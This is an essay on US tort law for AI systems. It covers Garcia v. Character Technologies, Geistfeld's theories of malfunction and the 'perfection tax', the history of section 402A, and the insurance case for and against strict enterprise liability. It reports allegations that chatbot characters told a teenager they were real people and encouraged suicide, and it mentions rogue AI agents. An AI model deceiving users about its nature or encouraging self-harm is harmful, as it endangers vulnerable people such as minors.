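Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for chatting with artificial characters, in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, became withdrawn, and died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google.

In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), a judge in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida rejected the defendants' argument that the app was a service. The ruling came on a motion to dismiss, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. The judge held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from its design, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia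 had objected to the design partly because the app did not confirm users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms and offered no way to exclude indecent content. The judge acknowledged that the conversations may have been what harmed Sewell, but reasoned that the alleged design defects had made them possible.

Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) describes this as a line between design and content. Geistfeld instead distinguishes between kinds of content. On his theory, the conversations would be the product if the company marketed them to adolescents, and the app was rated for ages twelve and up until August 2024. His approach seems to address the source of the harm more directly, since a missing age check injures nobody without the conversations that follow.

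It also departs further from existing cases. According to the Florida order, courts generally do not treat ideas, words or information as products. A printed field guide that lists a poisonous mushroom as edible contains a false statement of fact and is sold in a shop, so it appears to meet both of Geistfeld's criteria. To be consistent, he would have to accept strict liability for the guide or identify another difference between it and a chatbot.

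Free speech is another difficulty. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but the judge was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that it was speech. The free-speech group FIRE, on its page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls the judge's analysis cursory. If a higher court decides that such output is protected speech, a claim based on the chatbot's words will be more vulnerable than one based on its age checks. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, raises the possibility that early wins like Garcia's give plaintiffs false hope.

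*Garcia* is unlikely to resolve these questions. The judge refused in July 2025 to certify an early appeal, as McWaters and Stubblefield note in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (2026). In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle, before any jury had decided whether the app was defective. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings.

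Other courts will face the same question. In February 2026, California's Superior Court grouped several suits under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". Congress could also settle the question by statute. The AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim against their developers, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains. A rule that broad would seem to cover both the story writer and the companion, removing the distinction Geistfeld wants to draw.

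### The perfection tax

Once a court decides that an AI system is a product, the injured person must still prove a defect. Proving a malfunction is attractive because the person doesn't have to show that a safer alternative design existed. In his July 2026 paper, "Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI", Geistfeld argues that the Third Restatement's definition of a malfunction doesn't work for AI. The American Law Institute's blog, The ALI Adviser, posted the abstract, but the argument is Geistfeld's own.

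Nearly all malfunctions in physical goods come from manufacturing defects. Geistfeld argues that this is why the drafters defined malfunctions, like manufacturing defects, as departures from the maker's manifest intent.

This works for an airbag, which the maker designs to inflate when its sensors register certain physical triggers. If it inflates on time and the passenger is still hurt, the airbag met its specification and did not malfunction. The passenger can argue only that the design or the warnings should have been better.

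Developers usually give AI safety measures a goal, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". Geistfeld argues that the developer's manifest intent is then the safe outcome. Every crash departs from that intent and counts as a malfunction, even if the company designed the software carefully and the crash was unavoidable. The company is strictly liable whenever its safety measure is less than perfect, which Geistfeld calls a perfection tax.

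Liability for malfunctions might discourage safety, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose one chatbot has no filter and gives dangerous answers to 100 users in every million. A rival adds a filter meant to block all such answers, and it stops 95 of the 100. The rival must pay for any injuries caused by the remaining five, even if no one proves it was careless. The first company never aimed to block dangerous answers, so none of its 100 counts as a malfunction.

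An injured user could still sue the first company by pointing to the rival's filter as a safer alternative under the risk-utility test. But that user would have to prove more, which would be harder if nobody had yet built such a filter. The tax would therefore fall most heavily on companies that try a new safety measure before the law requires it.

### Would courts read a goal as a promise?

Geistfeld's argument depends on a court treating a coded goal, such as "do not crash," as an intention that no harm ever occur, which is doubtful. An airbag maker also wants every passenger to survive, but that hope is not the airbag's specification. A court could likewise treat the coded goal as the software's purpose and look for the specification in what the company built and tested.

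Content filters fit this reading. Many score each message and block those above a threshold. The developer chooses the threshold knowing that a stricter one would also block harmless messages. If the company in the example measured a 5 percent miss rate and released the filter anyway, it manifestly intended to sell a filter with that miss rate. A miss would then be part of the design, just as an airbag is designed not to inflate in a slow collision.

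That reading would remove most of the tax without a new theory, but it would let developers define their own malfunctions. If a company knowingly accepted a 40 percent miss rate, its misses would not count as malfunctions, and someone would have to challenge the design instead. The reading also works less well for systems that learn their behaviour from data, because their designers never write out a full list of triggers. The stated goal may be the clearest evidence of intent available to a judge, and plaintiffs' lawyers will certainly quote it.

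The perfection tax is therefore a real risk, but only in states whose courts use the Third Restatement's definition. Florida's supreme court adopted section 402A instead, so a Florida court has no obvious reason to impose the tax.

### What a warned consumer expects

Geistfeld proposes returning to section 402A and reading it as a tort warranty. A claim under a contract warranty can fail because the injured person did not buy from the defendant, the seller disclaimed the warranty, or the injured person gave notice too late. The tort warranty has none of these limits. A court would apply the consumer expectations test to the product's performance.

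Consumers adequately warned of the inherent dangers don't expect perfection, so the five dangerous answers would not be malfunctions merely because the filter missed them. If a faulty update switched the filter off for a day, the dangerous answers that got through would probably be malfunctions, because a warning about ordinary misses wouldn't lead people to expect the filter to be off.

This makes the warning very important, and Geistfeld's own rule limits what can count as one. If sellers cannot disclaim the tort warranty, a notice that only shifts the risk to the user should not help them. A statement under the chat box that AI makes mistakes comes close to that, since it doesn't describe the mistakes or how often they happen. A German court rejected a similar defence in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries despite the argument that people know not to trust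 AI blindly (Schneier, *AI and Liability*, 2026). The ruling does not bind American courts, but its reasoning would easily apply to a vague warning.

A better warning would give numbers. For cars, Geistfeld proposed an insurance premium that sums up the risk, but a chatbot has no obvious equivalent. Its developer could publish the share of dangerous requests that the filter missed in testing, though that share may vary with the user's age and the length of the conversation, and change with each update. It is also unclear what the user should do with the number. Under an official comment to section 402A, a product is not defective if it carries a warning and is safe when the user follows it. A saw owner can follow a warning to keep a hand away from the blade, but a user warned that a filter sometimes fails can only stop relying on it.

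People expect brakes to work, but few have a comparable expectation about how often a filter should fail, so the warning has to create the expectation that the court applies. Clune notes that many courts found the consumer expectations test too vague for design cases, and they may find it too vague here as well.

Cases involving children are even harder. Garcia alleged that her son was too immature to understand that the character he talked to was not real, and that many of the app's characters said they were real people when asked. A warning can hardly shape the expectations of a child who cannot understand it, especially when the product contradicts it.

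One solution would be to use the parents' expectations. Garcia claimed she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers, and the judge let her failure-to-warn claim go forward. But parents may never see a warning that appears inside an app. Sewell had downloaded the app himself, and his therapist, who did not know he was using it, blamed social media for his problems.

A court could instead ask what an ordinary 14-year-old expects. Warnings would then do little to reduce liability, and companies would have a strong reason to make the product safer for teenagers or keep them off it. Character.AI has since barred users under 18 from open-ended chat. This test also fits Geistfeld's October paper better. A company that markets a companion to adolescents has represented that it is reasonably safe for them, and it should not be able to withdraw that claim in a notice written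 for adults.

### What the drafters of section 402A meant

Geistfeld presents the tort warranty as the original meaning of section 402A, but George Priest argued in 1989 that the drafters meant strict liability to cover manufacturing defects, with only minor exceptions. If Priest is right, a malfunction under section 402A is little more than a manufacturing defect, and the Third Restatement's definition looks faithful to the original.

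Geistfeld builds on Michael Green's *The Unappreciated Congruity of the Second and Third Torts Restatements* (2009). Green argues that the Second Restatement's drafters focused on how a product performed and cared little about the source of the fault. A gun that goes off in its owner's hand without anyone touching the trigger is defective, and there is no need to trace the cause. The drafters took this idea from warranty law and spent most of their effort on removing the contract rules that blocked recovery. Green also finds a contradiction in Priest's claims that the drafters did not fully appreciate the distinctions between types of defect and that they intended to limit strict liability to one type.

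Robert Pushaw of Pepperdine University defends Priest in *The Original Understanding of Strict Products Liability*. His best-known evidence is that 51 of the 54 examples in the official comments to section 402A involve manufacturing defects, mostly in food and products for intimate bodily use. Green's explanation is that most earlier cases happened to be of this kind. The count seems weak evidence in any case, because contaminated food both departs from the producer's intent and fails to meet the expectations of the person who eats it, so both theories predict many such examples.

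Pushaw's stronger argument relies on section 402A's comments about consumer expectations and warnings. Following Priest, he reads these comments as limits on liability that courts later turned into grounds for imposing it. This reading counts against making consumer expectations the main test of a defect, but it fits the part of Geistfeld's remedy in which a warning protects the seller. Pushaw concedes that the drafters' intent can't be determined definitively and that they probably gave little thought to types of defect. That concession is close to Green's position, and it leaves Geistfeld's reading of section 402A plausible but unproven.

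Green's history also gives only limited support to a new rule on AI. He agrees with Priest that nobody expected section 402A to decide how much safety a maker should design into a product. A gun that fires by itself is an easy case under his account, but a filter that misses 5 percent of dangerous requests raises the question of how much safety is enough. Green also wrote to show that the Second and Third Restatements are consistent. He points out that the Third lets a court infer a defect from the circumstances of a product's performance, whether the fault lay in design or manufacture. A judge who accepts his history could use that rule for the gun, and perhaps for a filter that suddenly stops working, without giving up the Third Restatement.

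## Whether AI companies should pay for every injury their systems cause

Under all of Geistfeld's proposals, an injured person still has to show a defect, a malfunction or a careless decision. Many scholars of AI would drop that requirement in favour of strict enterprise liability, which would make a business pay for every injury its activity causes. If a household robot spilled a hot kettle on its owner, the company would pay for the burn however well it had designed the robot.

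Some proposals would limit strict liability to certain AI systems. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, recommends it only for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible for each. Matthew Scherer suggested in 2016 that strict liability should ordinarily apply to AI that a dedicated agency had not certified as safe. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan, Geistfeld's co-drafter at the Institute, cites Scherer as one of many authors who want to replace negligence.

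### The argument from opacity

Geistfeld sets out the case for strict enterprise liability, and his reply to it, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026). The case starts from the difficulty of finding out why an AI system did what it did. The robot's owner can easily show that it hit the kettle. To prove negligence, she must also show what the company should have done differently and that this would have prevented the burn. If even the company's engineers cannot trace the movement to a decision they made in training, she will probably fail. A claim of defective design faces the same difficulty, because it requires proof that a safer alternative would not have hit the kettle. According to an essay in Noema, the precaution must also be well established, which is a demanding requirement in a new field.

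A company that expects to win these suits has less reason to spend money on safety. Strict enterprise liability removes the question of fault, so the owner needs to prove only that the robot burned her. Since the company pays for every burn, it should adopt any precaution that costs less than the burns it prevents. No court has to work out which precautions those are. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) makes the popular version of this argument, that companies that expect to pay will look for risks before release.

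Finally, the company buys liability insurance to cover what it owes victims, and adds the premium to the price of the robot. Every buyer then contributes a little towards compensating the few people the robots burn. If all this is right, requiring proof of fault leaves victims uncompensated and makes robots more dangerous.

### How much proof is really missing

Geistfeld had surveyed American law on AI injuries some years earlier, in his part of Geistfeld, Karner and Koch's *Comparative Law Study on Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which the European Commission ordered in spring 2020 and received that November. His part covers federal and state statutes and how state tort law applies, first to AI in general and then to autonomous vehicles. Ernst Karner and Bernhard Koch wrote the European part, which contains the study's three use cases: autonomous vehicles, autonomous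 lawnmowers and harvesters, and drones.

The European countries compared differ on who must prove fault, which bears directly on the opacity argument. In some, the burden lies mainly on the injured person. Others generally shift it to the defendant or assign it case by case. Shifting the burden would help the robot's owner a good deal, because the company would have to pay unless it could show that it took reasonable care. But it would not have to pay for every burn. The difficulty of proving fault therefore doesn't by itself justify strict enterprise liability.

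Kenneth Abraham, who proposed the vehicle crash fund with Robert Rabin, and Catherine Sharkey of New York University doubt that the problem is so serious. In *Untangling AI Liability*, they point out that much of tort law judges outcomes and conduct against an objective standard. A court can decide that a driver drove badly without knowing what he was thinking, and it may not need to know how a model reached its answer either. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, likewise thinks that the opacity of AI calls for targeted changes to existing law rather than a new regime.

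Even under strict enterprise liability, the victim must still show that the AI system caused the injury. This is easy with a simple product like a kettle, but harder when an AI agent has worked for hours across several companies' services before something goes wrong. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who favours strict liability, says he expects AI harms to be fairly traceable to particular systems and the people behind them. He may be right about most injuries, but that traceability would also make fault easier to prove.

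Geistfeld's fleet records and his approach to malfunctions both reduce the problem of proof, because they are ways of judging an AI system without looking inside it. But he can't dismiss the problem altogether, because his own treatise uses it to justify strict liability for defective products, as Ramakrishnan notes. He therefore needs a reason why companies should pay for injuries caused by defects but not for every injury their systems cause, and the reason he gives is the cost of insurance.

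### Paying twice for the same burn

If the burned owner has health insurance, her insurer pays the hospital. Under strict enterprise liability, the robot company's liability insurer then pays damages for the same bill. She has paid for both policies, one through her health premium and the other through the price of the robot. Geistfeld argues that liability insurance "routinely indemnifies" people who already have cover, and that strict enterprise liability would massively increase this duplication.

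He grants, for the sake of argument, that strict liability might make AI safer than negligence would. Customers are still worse off if they pay more for the extra insurance than they gain in safety. Strict liability therefore helps them only if

*S* > *I*

where *S* is the safety benefit, meaning the fall in expected injury costs per customer, and *I* is the rise in what each customer pays for insurance against injury.

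An invented example shows how demanding this can be. Suppose household robots cause $100 of injuries per customer each year, and customers' own insurance covers all of it. Under negligence, the company pays nothing because nobody can prove fault. Under strict liability, its insurer pays for every injury and spends another 50 cents on lawyers and administration for each dollar of damages. The example leaves out the cost of making the robots safer and the overhead of health insurance.

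| Per customer per year | Strict liability prevents 40% of injuries | Strict liability prevents 70% of injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining injury costs | $60 | $30 |
| Safety benefit (*S*) | $40 | $70 |
| Added insurance cost (*I*) | $90 | $45 |
| Result for customers | $50 worse off | $25 better off |

In the first case, strict liability prevents 40 percent of injuries and customers are still worse off. In the second, they are better off, partly because fewer injuries are left to insure twice. Customers break even when injuries fall by 60 percent, which is a lot to expect from a change in liability rules.

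The arithmetic leaves out any value the second payment has to the customers who fund it. It has some value, since an injured customer who is paid twice can spend the money. But hardly anyone would choose to buy a second policy for the same hospital bill, so it seems fair to count the second payment mainly as a cost.

### When the health insurer wants its money back

The duplication is smaller if the health insurer can recover its payment from the damages, a right called subrogation. American courts traditionally ignore the victim's own insurance when they set damages, because a careless defendant should not benefit from premiums the victim paid. LSU Law Center's *The Collateral Source Rule* explains that victims can therefore collect twice, but must repay their insurer if they have a subrogation agreement.

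Most private health policies contain such an agreement, according to Advocate Magazine's *The Collateral Source Rule under the Affordable Care Act*. Medicare, the federal programme for older people, does not need one. The New York State courts have recognized its statutory right to seek repayment when liability insurance covers the same care.

In the example, if health insurers recovered every dollar and passed the savings on, their customers' premiums would fall by the full amount of the damages. The added insurance cost would then be only the 50 cents per dollar of damages spent on lawyers and administration. In the first case, the added cost would drop from $90 to $30, which is less than the $40 safety benefit, so strict liability would be the better rule. The break-even point would fall from a 60 percent reduction in injuries to a reduction of about one third.

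In practice, recoveries will be less complete. Insurers have to find out about the lawsuit and spend money pursuing repayment, which may not be worthwhile for a minor burn. Subrogation can also make a lawsuit worth much less to the victim, so fewer people will sue and the company will be under less pressure to improve the robot. Subrogation therefore weakens Geistfeld's argument but doesn't defeat it. Lawsuits are still an expensive way to deliver money to someone who already has insurance, even when nobody keeps a double payment.

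In his abstract, Geistfeld does not discuss bystanders, uninsurable disasters, or subrogation, although the size of the duplication depends on subrogation. He allows for people without insurance only by claiming that duplication is routine, which leaves room for exceptions.

### Losses with no other cover

Some robot owners have no health insurance, so the company's liability policy does not duplicate coverage they already have. Health insurance also does not replace lost wages or compensate for pain, so even well-insured victims can have large losses that only a tort claim would cover.

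These gaps probably matter less to the inequality than they seem to. If a fifth of the losses in the first case had no other cover, $12 of the $90 would buy real protection, leaving $78 of added cost against a $40 benefit. Low earners would also help insure the incomes of high earners, because every buyer pays the same price for a robot, but a surgeon with a burned hand can claim far more in lost earnings than a cleaner can.

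Still, the effect on individual owners can differ greatly from the average. Without a tort claim, an uninsured owner who suffers a serious burn may lose her savings, while allowing such claims slightly raises the price of a robot for every other owner. A policymaker who cared most about people in her position could reasonably accept a rule that fails Geistfeld's test. Universal health insurance would serve those people better, but courts cannot create it.

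Bystanders pose a deeper problem. The inequality makes sense for robot owners, who both pay the higher price and get the extra safety. But if the robot burns a visiting neighbour, she gets the protection of strict liability without paying towards it. Geistfeld could reply that when most businesses use AI, nearly everyone pays for AI liability through the prices of ordinary goods. That reply works fairly well for risks spread across the economy, but not for a neighbourhood full of delivery robots that mostly serve people elsewhere.

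### Disasters and the missing insurer

Both sides of this argument assume that insurance will be available. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) reports that insurers often doubt they can cover large AI losses, because they have little data on past incidents and fear very high costs. Some already exclude certain AI incidents from their policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that such gaps in coverage would also remove the pressure insurers put on businesses to manage their risks.

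Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think these fears are exaggerated. Existing liability policies already cover many AI injuries without mentioning AI, and they expect dedicated policies to develop as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance began with tiny amounts of cover and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. The comparison is encouraging for injuries like burns and car crashes, but less so for an accident that injures a million people at once, because all the claims would arrive together.

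The case for strict enterprise liability fails for a disaster of that size, because a bankrupt company cannot pay its victims and its owners have little financial reason to worry about losses beyond what the company is worth. Geistfeld's reply doesn't apply either, because there is no insurance for liability to duplicate. His inequality therefore gives no reason to prefer negligence for such risks.

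These risks concern Weil most. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), he argued that current law falls short because it requires proof of negligence and greatly limits punitive damages, which go beyond compensation to punish or deter. He wanted strict liability, broader punitive damages, and compulsory liability insurance for training and deploying some AI systems. After a small accident, punitive damages could make a company pay for having risked a much larger one whose damages it could never have covered.

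Weil (2026) returned to the subject in October with *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, in which he calls for three legal changes to hold AI companies responsible for what their systems do and for any risk of catastrophe. By then, the White House wanted lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, while experts doubted that American law covered agents that go rogue, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

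Geistfeld and Weil disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they have different kinds of accidents in mind. Geistfeld's argument works best for frequent, moderate injuries to insured customers, and Weil's for rare disasters, where the cost of duplicated health insurance is tiny compared with the harm. But a general rule of strict liability would also apply to the moderate injuries, and compulsory insurance would add to the cost that worries Geistfeld. Weil's proposal also needs insurers willing to sell the policies.

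### Negligence, with inspections before release

Like Geistfeld, Ramakrishnan opposes general strict liability, but he is mainly worried about lost benefits. A model that finds security flaws in software protects millions of people who never pay its developer. If the developer must pay for all the harm the model does but earns only part of the value the model creates, it may withhold a worthwhile tool. Under a negligence rule, courts can take those wider benefits into account.

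Ramakrishnan would use negligence law to address the difficulty of proving that a company was careless. If a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, a jury could find the company careless from that behaviour alone, without expert testimony about its training methods. In a stronger version, the company would have to persuade the jury that it had taken care. This is less generous to victims than Geistfeld's strict liability for malfunctions, since a careful company could still win. But it also covers systems that nobody has sold, such as a model used only inside a company or one copied by thieves, which products liability would often not cover. He would also extend negligence to some purely financial and emotional harms, for example when an AI sales agent defrauds a customer.

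Ramakrishnan does not think that any liability rule is enough. A company that studies its model's dangers creates evidence that victims can use against it, so the threat of lawsuits may discourage it from looking. Strict liability might ease this problem, because the company would pay whether or not it knew of the danger. The punitive damages Weil proposes could bring the problem back, since such damages usually depend on how badly the defendant behaved. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check that developers are investigating and reducing the risks before anyone is injured. For disasters, such checks seem much more promising than any rule about who pays afterwards.

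### Different rules for different uses

Abraham and Sharkey would apply negligence, products liability, strict liability or a special statute, depending on the use and the type of harm. They reject a single rule for all of AI. The vehicle crash fund would be an example of a special statute. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) similarly recommends strict liability for a subset of AI harms and lighter rules for technologies that are demonstrably safer, as autonomous vehicles may turn out to be.

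Geistfeld's inequality is more useful within this approach than as an objection to applying strict liability everywhere. Household robots that mostly injure their insured owners might fail the test, while the test might not even apply to delivery robots that mostly injure strangers. Nobody yet has good figures for either side of the inequality, and the figures would surely differ between a robot and a medical chatbot. The drawback of this approach is that courts would spend time deciding which rule applied, because one general-purpose model can run a robot, answer medical questions and write software.

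Abraham and Sharkey (2024) also argued in the *Yale Law Journal* that tort theory neglects liability insurance and that judges should consider evidence on whether a risk is insurable. Geistfeld agrees about the neglect, but he asks whether owners benefit from paying for the coverage. Insurers may be willing to cover every burn from a household robot, and the owners may still be better off without paying for it.
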